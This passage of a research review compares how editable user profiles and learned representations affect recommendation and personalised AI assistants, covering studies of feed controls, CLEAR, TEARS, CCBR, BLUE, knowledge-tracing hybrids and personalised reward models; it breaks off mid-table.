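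Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) got much better results from some of the same controls in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Each of their automated accounts watched 40 videos on one political or religious topic, then used a single control up to 40 times. The table compares the share of unwanted recommendations that each control removed or prevented.

| Control | Mozilla: recommendations similar to a rejected video | Liu and colleagues: topic's share of the home page |
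|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The results for "Not interested" probably differ because people and automated accounts behave differently. The automated accounts rejected a video from the topic's channels whenever one appeared on the home page, and watched nothing else in the meantime. Mozilla's volunteers clicked when they chose to and may have kept watching similar videos. The button can therefore work well for someone who uses it persistently and stops watching the topic, but do little for most people. Liu and colleagues had only five accounts for each combination of control and topic, so their percentages are rough.

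They also found that none of the controls significantly reduced the topic on the pages where people watch a video, which have their own list of recommendations. "Don't recommend channel" removed nearly all videos from the rejected channels, but other channels on the topic still supplied 16% to 24% of the home page. Deleting videos from the history, the correction that defenders of learned models tend to favour, removed 77% of the topic on average, but the accounts had deleted everything they had watched on it. In one of the four topics, this reduced the share only from 32% to 24%. In a survey of US adults by the same team, 44% didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed.

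The effects of corrections also faded. In December 2021, one of Mozilla's volunteers removed a video about a grandmother's bones from their YouTube watch history. A week later, YouTube was recommending other videos from the same series, about people who had eaten or drunk something dangerous, and it was still doing so three months later. A second volunteer complained that unwanted videos always came back eventually.

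Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested this on TikTok with a more controlled method. They trained accounts to get videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then made copies with identical viewing histories. Some copies skipped every video on the topic, and others marked each one "Not interested". Both methods reduced how much of the topic appeared in the feed, and the button usually worked better. After 200 videos, some of the copies started watching the topic again, and many of their feeds soon filled with it. This happened more often with cooking and fitness than with sports betting.

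TikTok's response is reasonable if the person has changed their mind, but harmful if they asked not to see sports betting because they can't resist watching it. The accounts started watching the topic at the same time as they stopped clicking "Not interested", so the experiment can't show whether the clicks would have kept working otherwise. But the result is what one would expect if TikTok treats "Not interested" as evidence about a person's tastes that later viewing can outweigh.

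### Keeping instructions apart from evidence

Meta's CLEAR, by contrast, treats each edit as an instruction that doesn't expire and that later inference can't override. Inferred interests may expire when the behaviour they're based on becomes too old.

Instagram offers this as a feature called "Your Algorithm". According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), it began in December 2025 with Reels, the app's short videos, and had reached the main feed by June 2026. People can type in what they want to see more or less of, and some recommended posts are labeled with the interest behind them, such as "From Running". The controls cover only topics. Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that people can't use them to ask for more posts from accounts they follow.

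Reviewers accepted 88.5% of the displayed interests, which leaves roughly two wrong entries per person, although this figure does not count interests missing from the list. Guo and colleagues keep an inferred interest only if at least three past actions support it. In a comparison with reference profiles written by a language model, this rule raised the share of correct interests from 70% to 77% but reduced the share of reference interests found from 46% to 29%.

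A recommender can store a user's new interest and still not show videos that match it. A large recommender first picks a limited set of candidate videos and then ranks them, so if a user adds "painting" and the set contains no painting videos, ranking can't produce any. CLEAR therefore searches for videos that match the new interest and adds them to the candidates. It temporarily raises their scores and can reserve a few of the top positions for them. If the user watches them, the ordinary recommender begins to learn the interest from behaviour. CLEAR also counts how many videos on each interest the user has recently seen and cuts back the extra ones when the count is high, so that one request doesn't dominate the feed.

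On average, users got at least one matching video on the same day for 79.6% of the interests they had added. One video is a low threshold, and the average includes only people who watched more than ten videos after making the change. The system itself classifies videos as matching, but a separate AI model that examined the videos gave the same result in 87.2% of sampled cases. For 82.6% of eligible users who had added an interest, matching videos made up at least 5% of their recommendations.

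To measure how much of this came from CLEAR, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions with more and more of these steps switched off. Removing the higher scores lowered same-day delivery by 8.7 percentage points, removing the reserved positions lowered it by another 11.1, and removing the search for matching videos lowered it by another 13.7, for a total of 33.5 points. The order of removal affects the individual figures but not the total. With everything switched off, many new interests still received a matching video, since the ordinary recommender sometimes serves painting videos. The 33.5 points are therefore a much better measure of what an edit achieves than the 79.6%.

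This is stronger evidence than any test of UPR or SteerEval, because it comes from a randomised comparison on a live service. It also shows that a readable entry can steer a recommender whose other information about the user stays hidden, provided developers connect the entry to every stage that matters.

The evidence on removing topics is weaker. CLEAR's ordinary filter blocks videos that belong to a suppressed topic's group. In another randomised experiment, Guo and colleagues added a step that also lowers the rank of similar videos. The share of suppressed topics that reappeared fell by 11.8% on the same day, 21.8% after a week, 15.3% after two weeks and 24.0% after four weeks, so the effect evidently didn't wear off within a month. But these are relative reductions, and they don't report how often suppressed topics reappeared without the extra step. If half had reappeared within four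 weeks, the extra step would have cut that to 38%; if 5% had, it would have cut that to 3.8%. A user who has asked never to see horror would consider the filter a failure at 38% and a success at 3.8%.

Videos that people had asked for got more likes than other recommendations, but also more skips and less viewing time. When people used the feed's controls on these videos, requests for more outnumbered requests for less by 6.4 to 1, compared with 2.9 to 1 for other recommendations. The requested videos also did better than videos people found through Instagram's search, with nearly twice the rate of likes and 26% more viewing time.

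One possible reason is that people ask for things they would like to be interested in and then watch something else. Another is that CLEAR serves videos on a new interest before it has learned which ones a person enjoys, so those videos may be less well chosen. The comparison isn't randomised and can't separate these explanations. It also can't show whether people who edit their interests end up with a better feed overall.

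Meta designed the system, chose the measures and ran all of these tests. Outsiders could check the most important claims with the method Kaplan and colleagues used on TikTok. They could copy an Instagram account, suppress a topic on one copy, have both copies watch the same videos for a month, and count how often the topic came back on each.

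## Whether hybrid designs remove the conflict

Meta's CLEAR lets users edit a list of interests that feeds into a recommender, but the recommender's other information about them stays hidden. Many researchers now favour designs of this kind, hoping that a learned model can provide accuracy while a readable part allows correction. Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert (2025) argue in *TEARS* that scrutability can even improve performance, and Öncel and colleagues say that developers can add control to an existing recommender with modest overhead.

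Whether a hybrid design removes the conflict depends largely on whether a person's history can affect predictions without going through the editable profile. For example, a guest's horror ratings might add "enjoys horror" to the profile of a film account, and the owner might then delete it. If predictions use only the profile, the guest's ratings lose their influence, at least until the service rewrites the profile. If predictions also use the ratings directly, horror films keep some of their advantage.

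A bypass may also leave the profile with little influence after training. The service computes the profile *Z* from the history *H*, so the profile gives a predictor that already has the whole history no further information about the outcome *Y* (*I*(*Y*; *Z* | *H*) = 0). A profile can still help a real predictor, as Spotify's text profiles did. But the profile and the history always agree in the training data, so training includes no examples of the disagreement that a correction creates.

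### Designs with a single route

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh and colleagues, 2020) gave the single-route design its usual name. A network first predicts named concepts from the raw data, and a second stage predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. Correcting a concept therefore changes the final prediction at once. BKT has a similar structure, with its mastery probabilities as the concepts.

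Mysore and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to recommending documents. Their system, LACE, describes each reader by a short list of concepts drawn from documents the reader has used, and the reader can edit the list. But LACE also computes a vector for each concept from the reader's documents, so two people with the same concept on their lists can get different recommendations, and neither can inspect the vectors that caused the difference. Penaloza and colleagues object to keyword lists in general for a different reason, which is that people have to work through too many entries.

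Berthon and van der Schaar (2025) proposed language bottleneck models for tutoring, in which one language model summarizes what a student knows and a second predicts the student's answers from that summary alone. They report accuracy that rivals that of established knowledge-tracing models. If a teacher edits the summary to say that the student has mastered fractions, the second model has no record of earlier wrong answers that would contradict the change. Unlike with BKT, the teacher can't calculate how much the predictions will change.

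The most detailed accuracy figures for a text bottleneck come from CCBR, a system by Öncel and colleagues. Multimodal models describe each item from its picture, trailer or audio, without its title. A language model condenses the descriptions of the items in a person's history into a profile, and a text encoder turns the profile into a vector. Training moves this vector closer to the one that a standard recommender computes from the same history. CCBR then scores items with a retrained copy of that recommender's final stage. The standard recommender's vector is used to guide training, but in normal use only the text determines the recommendations.

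Öncel and colleagues paired CCBR with seven learned recommenders on three datasets. CCBR had a lower NDCG over the top 100 items than the learned model in all 21 comparisons. A service would presumably pick the best recommender of each kind, so the table compares those.

| Dataset | Items | Best learned model | Best text bottleneck | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (MovieLens) | 11,355 | 0.515 | 0.496 | 4% |
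| Clothes (H&M) | 1,943 | 0.270 | 0.222 | 18% |
| Music (Million Song Dataset) | 31,046 | 0.462 | 0.338 | 27% |

The loss of accuracy was modest for films but not for music. In a catalogue of 31,000 tracks, hundreds may fit a phrase like "melancholy acoustic folk", and the profile doesn't record which of them a listener's fellow fans play. But some of the loss came from how CCBR processed the text. When the researchers used a small language model as the text encoder and simplified the training, average NDCG rose by 14% on music, 8% on clothes and 1% on films, with no change to the editable profiles.

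To test corrections, a language model added or removed one genre, colour or musical tag in each profile. The number of top 20 items with that attribute generally rose after additions and fell after removals, though edits about rare types of clothing had almost no effect.

Getting CCBR to respond to a change from "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror" was harder. The edit reliably reduced the number of horror films only after the researchers had retrained the model on profiles that listed dislikes, taken from films rated two stars or lower, as well as likes. This result supports Ramos and colleagues, who had blamed UPR's weak response to negative edits on the scarcity of dislikes in their training data. Developers can therefore fix the problem only if users have recorded dislikes, and the clothing and music datasets contained only purchases and plays.

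For users with a known history, CCBR can replace the text vector with one computed from the embeddings of their past items, which gives higher accuracy. An edited profile has to use the text vector, so a user who corrects one sentence would get less accurate recommendations on every subject, including those unrelated to the correction.

### Blending text with a learned embedding

TEARS keeps both routes open all the time. A language model writes a summary of roughly 170 words from up to 50 of a person's ratings, and a text encoder turns it into a vector *s*. A standard recommender computes another vector *r* from the same ratings. TEARS then scores items from the blend

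*z* = *αs* + (1 − *α*)*r*

where *α* is the weight on the text. At *α* = 1 only the text counts, and at *α* = 0 only the learned vector does. The developer or the user can change *α* at any time without retraining.

The effect on a correction is easiest to see with scores. Suppose a horror film scores 0.8 on both the text and the learned side, and the user's edit lowers the text score by 1.0, to −0.2. With half the weight on the text, the blended score falls by only 0.5:

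| Weight on the text | Horror film before the edit | Horror film after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

A comedy that scores 0.25 on both sides would rank above the horror film only in the first row. The old inference still contributes 0.4 in the second row and 0.67 in the third. At half weight, the blended score would fall to −0.2 only if the text score fell to −1.2, so the user would have to overstate the dislike.

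TEARS blends vectors before scoring, so its scores may not follow this arithmetic exactly. Penaloza and colleagues measured the effect by having a language model swap each user's favourite and least favourite genres in the summary. They then calculated NDCG over the top 20 items, counting every item of a given genre as relevant. Across their models and datasets, the edits had 25% to 64% as much effect at half weight as with text alone.

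The paper also reports accuracy for the same systems, so its results are among the few that show correctability and accuracy together. The table gives the figures for a version built on the MacridVAE recommender, with summaries and edits by GPT-4-turbo. Accuracy is measured as standard NDCG over the top 20 recommendations.

| Measure | MovieLens | Netflix | Goodbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of MacridVAE alone | 0.260 | 0.529 | 0.170 |
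| Accuracy of the blend at its best weight | 0.280 | 0.535 | 0.175 |
| Accuracy with text only | 0.264 | 0.494 | 0.159 |
| Best weight on the text | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Rise of the new favourite genre, text only | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Rise of the new favourite genre, half weight | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

The MovieLens column is the best evidence for hybrid designs. At a weight of 0.5, the blend was more accurate than the learned model and still responded clearly to edits, though about half as much as with text alone.

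In the text-only row (*α* = 1), TEARS is a strict bottleneck that uses only the text to make recommendations. It slightly beat MacridVAE on MovieLens and was about 6.5% behind on the other two datasets. A version trained on text without any learned model scored lower on all three (0.253, 0.491 and 0.153). A learned model can therefore improve a readable one during training without influencing the recommendations afterwards.

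This depends on training the two vectors to match. Each encoder produces a mean and a spread for every entry, and TEARS adds a penalty equal to the squared gap between the means plus the squared gap between the spreads. If one entry has means of 0.2 and 0.8 and spreads of 0.5 and 0.3, the penalty is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. In one test on MovieLens, removing the penalty reduced the rise of the new favourite genre from 0.74 to 0.41. Also joining the vectors end to end, instead of averaging them, reduced the rise to 0.06. If a developer simply gives a predictor both kinds of input, the profile may have hardly any effect.

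Tuning for accuracy can also weaken edits. RecVAE was the most accurate learned model that Penaloza and colleagues tried. With GPT-4-turbo's summaries, it was most accurate on Netflix and Goodbooks when the text had a weight of only 0.16. A company that chose the weight by accuracy would get the result shown in the last row of the horror example.

The accuracy gains may not generalize either. Öncel and colleagues, whose team includes two of TEARS's developers, ran TEARS on their own three datasets with the weight fixed at 0.5. It scored below the learned model in all six comparisons. For one of the two recommenders, it scored 0.484 against 0.515 on films and 0.295 against 0.384 on music. The original study tuned the weight for each model and dataset, and doing the same here might have closed some of the gap.

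Smaller edits had modest effects even with text alone. Penaloza and colleagues picked an item ranked between 100th and 500th and replaced one sentence of the summary with five words hinting at the item's plot or themes. On average, the item rose by tens of places. *It's a Wonderful Life*, for example, rose from 259th to 235th, a change no user would notice.

Short requests such as "More action movies" worked at half weight, but "Less action movies" tended to increase the number of action movies recommended. Zhou and colleagues' test of embeddings had a similar result. The researchers avoided this problem by subtracting the text vector from the learned one.

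Penaloza and colleagues also tried replacing the written summary with the share of each genre among the items a person had liked. Blended with RecVAE, these shares reached an NDCG of 0.266 on MovieLens, 0.542 on Netflix and 0.176 on Goodbooks, compared with 0.273, 0.543 and 0.181 for GPT-4-turbo's summaries. On their own, the shares beat the summaries on two of the three datasets. Users could therefore adjust genre percentages with sliders instead of editing prose, with little loss of accuracy, though the percentages can't express a taste for particular plots or themes.

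Loepp and colleagues built such a blend in 2019 with their tag sliders. Their system, TagMF, scales the slider weights so that they have the same length as the user's stored tag profile when every chosen slider is at its maximum. The user's instructions can therefore match the stored profile in size but never exceed it. Returning the sliders to zero restores the original recommendations, which is useful for a passing mood but not for a lasting correction.

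TagMF was slightly more accurate than ordinary matrix factorisation on recorded ratings. This is weak evidence, because the tests used samples of only 10% and 1% of users, and Loepp and colleagues think the ordinary version was overfitting.

### Profiles that a learned model rewards

Another approach is to train the model that writes the profile. Most systems prompt a language model for a summary and use the result as is, since there is no correct profile to train it on. BLUE, by Tan and colleagues, scores profiles with a separate embedding model. The profile-writing model produces several candidates for each person, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that score above the average for that person's candidates.

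Most of the score depends on how close the profile's embedding is to the item the person chose next, relative to other items. For example, the similarity might be 0.6 for the chosen item and 0.5 and 0.4 for two others. BLUE divides each similarity by a constant, say 0.1, and converts the results into shares that add up to 1, so the chosen item gets 67%. If a rewritten profile raises the chosen item's similarity to 0.7, the item's share rises to 84%. The reward is the logarithm of that share, so it rises from −0.41 to −0.17. BLUE also applies the test in the other direction, comparing the chosen item with the profiles of different users. It adds a point if the profile-writing model can use the profile to pick the next item in a multiple-choice question.

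Tan and colleagues trained BLUE on clothing purchases and tested it on clothing and four other domains, using an embedding model they had not adapted to recommendation. The table gives NDCG over the top ten when the system ranks the next item among 99 others.

| Domain | Full history as text | Profile only | Profile and last ten interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 0.091 | 0.143 | 0.173 |
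| Books | 0.134 | 0.291 | 0.329 |
| Electronics | 0.105 | 0.130 | 0.143 |
| Sports | 0.131 | 0.196 | 0.198 |
| Local businesses | 0.123 | 0.202 | 0.264 |

The profile worked much better than the raw history from which BLUE wrote it, which shows that this embedding model could do little with a long list of purchases. Adding the last ten interactions improved the result by 1% to 31%, so the value of the bypass varies widely between domains.

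The first column is an easy baseline to beat. Tan and colleagues also trained the embedding model and compared BLUE with standard learned recommenders trained in the same domain. BLUE, again with the last ten interactions, narrowly had the best average NDCG (0.330 against 0.328). It won on books and local businesses but lost badly on clothes (0.240 against 0.364) and electronics (0.200 against 0.362). Three of the learned models put the right item in the top ten more often, 56% to 58% of the time on average against BLUE's 52%.

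The reward does not depend on whether the profile is true. Suppose someone often buys baby clothes for a sister's child. "A new parent who shops for an infant" would probably earn a better reward than "buys gifts for a relative", because parents buy more of the things this shopper is likely to buy next. Balog and colleagues' participants had already rejected many statements that predicted their ratings well, and those statements came from a simple formula. A language model trained on predictions has far more ways to produce false descriptions that predict well.

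The multiple-choice question is meant to keep the text informative, but it has little effect on ranking. When Tan and colleagues removed it from the reward, NDCG on clothes fell only from 0.173 to 0.172, while accuracy on the questions fell from 56% to 51%. The question also tests only whether the profile predicts behaviour, not whether the user would agree with it.

It is hard for an outsider to judge whether a profile is true. The paper's own case study contradicts itself about one shopper. The main text says BLUE correctly finds that the shopper mainly wants practical workwear, while other methods overemphasise children's clothes. The caption of the accompanying figure says BLUE correctly picks up the interest in children's clothes, while the others mistakenly focus on workwear. Only the shopper could say which description is right, and the main results don't include anyone's judgement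 of their own profile.

If the shopper changed "new parent" to "aunt", the last ten purchases, still full of baby clothes, would continue to influence the ranking. BLUE would also be just as likely to write "parent" the next time it generated a profile from the history, unless the developer stored the correction and supplied it to the profile-writing model.

### Readable numbers computed from a hidden state

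Most hybrid tutoring models keep a neural network's hidden state as the user model and compute a readable number from it. *Improving Interpretability of Deep Sequential Knowledge Tracing Models with Question-centric Cognitive Representations* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares several such designs with ordinary neural networks.

Deep-IRT (Yeung, 2019) uses a network with a separate memory (DKVMN) to estimate the student's ability and the skill's difficulty, then puts both into the formula from item response theory. A teacher can see whether a low forecast comes from low ability or a hard skill.

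Chen and colleagues' model, QIKT, adds up three scores and converts the sum into the probability that the student will answer the next question correctly. The scores represent what the student has gained from particular questions, the student's general mastery, and the student's ability to apply that knowledge to the next question. If the scores are 0.5, −0.8 and −0.2, the sum is −0.5 and the forecast is 38%. A teacher who raised the mastery score from −0.8 to 1.2 would raise the forecast to 82%.

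Changing only the mastery score would be incomplete, because it wouldn't change the hidden state from which QIKT also computes the application score. That score would stay at −0.2, as if the student still hadn't mastered the material. The mastery score also sums entries for all skills, so it doesn't measure mastery of fractions specifically.

Of the hybrid designs, RegKT, by Girard and colleagues, does the least to remove the conflict. It is DKT with an extra output that estimates the student's overall ability. Before training, the researchers fit a simple item response model to get an ability value for each student. During training, they penalise the network when its own estimate at the end of the sequence differs from that value. But the network computes its forecasts directly from the hidden state, without using the ability estimate, so a teacher who changed the estimate would not change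 the forecasts.

| Model | Compared with | Difference in AUC | What changing the readable number affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-IRT | DKVMN | −0.001 to 0.000 | The current forecast |
| QIKT | QIKT without the readable final step | −0.001 to +0.008 | Part of the current forecast |
| RegKT | DKT | +0.003 to +0.031 | Nothing |

Accuracy is not the obstacle for these hybrid designs. The readable final step in QIKT lowered accuracy by at most 0.001, and the penalty in RegKT seems to have improved accuracy by reducing overfitting on small datasets. QIKT also beat DKT by 0.026 to 0.036, but it had information about individual questions that DKT lacked. IEKT, a network with the same information but no readable step, did about as well as QIKT.

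These models lack a readable number that carries over to the next update, as BKT's probability of mastery does. In the three hybrids, the network computes a new number from its hidden state after every answer and discards any value the teacher entered. RegKT's estimate can still be useful on a dashboard because it helps a teacher see when the network is wrong about a student, but the teacher has no way to correct it.

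A developer could make a correction last in QIKT by storing the teacher's change as an extra term of +2 and adding it to the sum in the final step for every later question on fractions. But the network's own mastery score would also rise as the student got more answers right, so the stored term would push the forecasts too high unless the developer gradually reduced it. Neither paper tests corrections.

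### Requests on top of an unchanged model

A service can also leave its user model unchanged and score the user's requests separately. According to Öncel and colleagues, CTRL-Rec (Carroll and colleagues, 2025) does this by estimating how a request in ordinary language changes a person's interest in each item and combining that estimate with the standard recommender's prediction of engagement.

Suppose the engagement model scores a horror film 0.9 and a comedy 0.6, and the request "less horror" subtracts 0.4 from the horror film's score. The comedy now leads, 0.6 to 0.5. The rest of the ranking keeps the learned model's full accuracy, and because the request is stored separately, refitting the engagement model can't erase it. But the engagement model still predicts that the owner likes horror. If the guest comes back and the horror film's engagement score rises to 1.1, its total becomes 0.7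 and it ranks above the comedy again, even though the request is still in force.

TEARS has the same weakness, because its learned vector also keeps changing with behaviour. In any design that adds a correction to a learned score, enough contrary behaviour can outweigh the correction. CLEAR avoids this for suppressed topics by filtering them out instead of lowering their scores. The system can then use the learned model for everything the user hasn't disputed and follow the user's instruction on the rest. This looks like the most promising way to get both correctability and predictive accuracy, because most corrections concern a few topics and the system can keep the bypass for all the others.

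A filter works only as well as the labels on the items. A horror filter removes films labelled as horror, but the embedding can still bring in similar films that lack the label, as evidently happened with CLEAR's ordinary filter. A strict bottleneck has less trouble with unlabelled films because the ratings that once suggested an interest in horror no longer affect the scores.

### Accuracy and correction measured together

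Among studies of these hybrids, those of TEARS and CCBR most clearly measure both accuracy and the effect of edits on the same system. Both show the expected trade-off. For the version of TEARS built on MacridVAE, closing the bypass roughly doubled or tripled the effect of an edit that promoted a genre, but reduced accuracy by about 6% on MovieLens, 8% on Netflix and 9% on Goodbooks. CCBR's accuracy losses were similar on films but much larger on music.

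Both studies used language models to make the edits and measured accuracy with the original profiles, so they don't show whether correcting a profile improves predictions, which is what matters to a user with a real mistake to fix. Swapping someone's favourite and least favourite genres makes a true profile false, so a system that responds well to the swap should become less accurate for that person, whereas correcting a real mistake should make it more accurate.

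Neither study followed an edit over time. The evidence from feedback buttons suggests that a bypass does most harm in the period after an edit, because each new interaction can strengthen the belief that the user tried to remove. A fair test would recruit people who have found errors in their own profiles, let them correct the errors, and randomly assign them to a bottleneck, a blend or a blend with a filter. After a month, the researchers could count how often the rejected topics had come back and ask people to rate the recommendations on subjects they had never edited.

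## Written memories and hidden inferences in AI assistants

CLEAR can filter out a topic because each video in its catalogue has a topic label. An AI assistant writes a new reply every time, so a correction has to change the information the language model uses to write it. Suppose someone asks an assistant for recipes suitable for their diabetic mother, and from then on the assistant treats the user as diabetic. The mistake could be in any of four places.

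| Place | What it contains in the example | Readable? | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written memory | "User has diabetes" | Yes | Edit or delete the sentence |
| Past conversations the assistant can search | The request and the replies to it | Yes, but scattered | Delete messages or whole conversations |
| Learned vector or soft prompt | Numbers fitted to past conversations | No | Change the data and recompute |
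| Hidden state during a conversation | Values computed from all the text so far | Only with special tools | State the truth, or alter the values |

A soft prompt is a short series of vectors that the system inserts where word embeddings would normally go, although these vectors don't correspond to any words.

An assistant can use all four at once. Even if it stores only the written memory, it can infer things about the user from the current conversation without using that memory. Deleting "User has diabetes" won't help if the user's next question mentions insulin and the model infers diabetes again.

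### Predicting which reply a user prefers

Researchers have compared text and vectors by using each to predict which of two replies to the same prompt a particular user chose. They usually do this with a reward model, a network that gives each reply a score. If the scores are *r*A and *r*B, the predicted chance that the user prefers reply A to reply B is σ(*r*A − *r*B), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 give a 69% chance. An ordinary reward model gives a reply the same score for everyone, so if half of users like short answers and half like long ones, it can do no better than chance. A personalised reward model also takes in a description of the user, *z*, which can be a vector or text.

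*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces VPL, a method that represents each user as a vector. VPL turns each of the user's past choices between two replies into a pair of embeddings, one for each reply. An encoder combines these pairs into a mean and a spread for every entry of the user's vector. The system draws a vector from this distribution and uses it with a new reply's embedding to score that reply.

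Training increases the log probability of the person's actual choices minus a penalty for moving the distribution away from a default. If the default has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, the penalty for an entry with mean *m* and spread *s* is ½(*m*² + *s*² − 1 − ln *s*²). For an entry with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5, the penalty is 0.82, so using the entry improves the training objective only if it raises the log probability by more than 0.82.

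Users can't edit the vector, but they can make more choices, and the system can use the spreads to decide which choices to ask for. In simulated robot tasks, a system that asked the most informative questions needed half as many answers to reach the same performance. This is a more efficient version of correcting a recommender's data.

*Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents PLUS, a system that represents users' preferences as text. One language model summarises the user's preferences in under 50 or 100 words, and a reward model takes the summary and each reply as input. Training alternates between the two models. The reward model learns to predict users' choices from the current summaries, and the summariser then learns by reinforcement to write summaries that improve those predictions.

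The summariser's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the user's actual choice. Suppose a user chose a reply about cats over one about dogs. With the summary "prefers short, factual information", the reward model might score the cat reply 0.2 higher, which gives a probability of 55% and a reward of −0.60. With "interested in cat behaviour", it might score the cat reply 2 higher, which gives 88% and −0.13. BLUE, by Tan and colleagues, trains its profiles in a similar way but keeps the scoring model fixed while doing so.

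Nam and colleagues tested PLUS on two sets of simulated users and one of real people. In Pets, users prefer either cats or dogs, and a harder version tests the trained models on users who prefer birds or rabbits. In UltraFeedback, users value different qualities in a reply, such as honesty or helpfulness. PRISM contains conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 20 language models. The table gives the percentage of choices that a reward model with half a billion parameters predicted correctly.

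| Dataset | No user information | VPL vector | Past choices as text | Untrained summary | PLUS summary | Preferences given directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, cats and dogs | 44.2 | 100 | 100 | 96.2 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Pets, birds and rabbits | 49.5 | 44.8 | 72.5 | 85.8 | 93.7 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two qualities | 58.1 | 58.4 | 59.6 | 59.9 | 69.4 | 69.1 |
| UltraFeedback, four qualities | 53.5 | 54.2 | 57.2 | 56.9 | 62.1 | 70.6 |
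| PRISM, known users | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 61.3 | 62.9 | 62.6 |
| PRISM, new users | 62.9 | 59.1 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 59.7 | 62.3 |

The example of birds and rabbits shows the clearest advantage of text. VPL's encoder had learned only to separate cat lovers from dog lovers, whereas a language model can use the word "rabbit" in a summary even if no user in the training data liked rabbits.

The results for real people are much weaker. For people in the training data, PLUS did about three points better than a model with no user information, but it did about three points worse for new people. With roughly 1,000 test comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Nam and colleagues suspect that 1,000 training users were too few for such varied preferences, and that predicting the majority's choice therefore worked better for new people.

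VPL's poor scores on UltraFeedback are also surprising, because Poddar and colleagues had reported 75% to 76% with two qualities. They drew each user's past choices from a pool of only 100 questions, or 16 for their larger model, a setup they compare to a survey. With so few questions, the encoder can learn what each answer reveals about a user. Nam and colleagues used past conversations whose content differed between training and testing. Vectors may therefore suit a service that asks everyone the same questions better than one that has to learn from whatever people discuss.

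### Summaries that would fit anyone

Training made the summaries much more useful. With two qualities, a reward model of 3 billion parameters was 59.3% accurate using summaries by GPT-4o and 69.9% accurate using summaries by a much smaller model trained with PLUS. However, two models trained together could develop a private code, in which words affect the scores in ways a reader wouldn't guess.

The summaries also helped models that were not used in the training, which is some evidence against this. In PRISM's conversations on controversial subjects, a PLUS summary raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting choices from 52% to 73%. The newer GPT-4.1 improved only from 69% to 72%, and not at all for new users.

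But many of the summaries are vague. One describes a preference for "a balanced response between detail and brevity", which most people would accept as true of themselves. GPT-4o's gain may have come partly from being reminded what people generally like. Swapping summaries between people would test this, but Nam and colleagues don't report such a test.

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a description of each PRISM user from the user's choices. A second model judged whether the description matched what the user had said they wanted from an assistant. When the largest model wrote the descriptions, 56% matched, but 46% to 47% still matched when the researchers paired descriptions with randomly chosen users. A user who finds nothing wrong with such a description therefore hasn't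 learned much about whether it is accurate.

Nam and colleagues suggest inviting users to edit their summaries, but they didn't test whether an edit changes the predictions. Developers should probably check this, because edits in UPR raised the predicted ratings of nearly all films together.

With a PLUS summary, GPT-4o's replies to new users beat its ordinary replies in 72% of comparisons. But a reward model judged these comparisons using people's ratings of their own priorities, and it predicted new users' real choices only 62% of the time.

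### Text and vectors on real users

Ryan and colleagues also compared a wider range of methods on users of PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models. One method imitates ChatGPT's memory by having a language model write one to five insights after each interaction. The table gives accuracy for versions built on a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
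|---|---|---|
| Language model, no user information | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| Language model with a list of memories | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| Language model with a description and past choices | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| VPL vector | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| Trained reward model, no user information | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Trained reward model with a description and past choices | 69.7% | 62.7% |

Text did better than the vector on Chatbot Arena and worse on PRISM, although the margins of error on Chatbot Arena are 4 to 6 points. The test isn't quite fair, since VPL was trained on the task and the language models that read the text were not. A reward model that ignored the user far outperformed both. It had learned from many more comparisons than VPL, and most of what makes a reply good is evidently common to many users.

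With a 70-billion-parameter model, adding examples of a person's past choices raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 57% to 62%, while adding only a written description lowered it to 54%. But what the model infers from past choices is hard to correct, because the examples don't show it. A user can see that they once preferred a long answer about tax, but not whether the assistant inferred that they like long answers or that they worry about money.

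In another comparison, *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on three datasets. The most accurate on all three was a reward model that learns a vector, called an embedding, for each user. That model can't handle users who weren't in the training data. Two of the datasets used simulated preferences, and the third had only five people, each with a great many choices. Some forms of personalisation also reduced performance on general tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%. A service that judged a user model only by how well it predicted the user's choices would miss this drop.

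### Memories made of numbers

Assistants also have to answer questions that depend on a long history. *Latent Personal Memory* (Das, Amballa and colleagues, 2026) replaces the text of that history with about 65,000 numbers per user, arranged in slots. For each new question, a shared network weights the slots by relevance and combines them into a soft prompt for the language model, which stays unchanged.

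Suppose a user has two slots, (2, 0) and (0, 1). For a question about food, the model might weight them 0.8 and 0.2, which gives (1.6, 0.2). For a question about travel, it might weight them 0.1 and 0.9, which gives (0.2, 0.9). Changing the first slot affects the answers to both questions, so editing a slot has the same kind of side effects as editing an embedding.

Das and colleagues tested the method on PersonaMem, a set of 589 multiple-choice questions about 20 users. The table compares the method with giving the model the whole history and with text retrieval, which finds the eight most relevant passages. All three approaches used a language model with 8 billion parameters.

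| Type of question | Whole history | Text retrieval | Latent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 46.6% | 52.7% | 35.6% |
| Suggesting new ideas | 6.5% | 20.4% | 3.2% |
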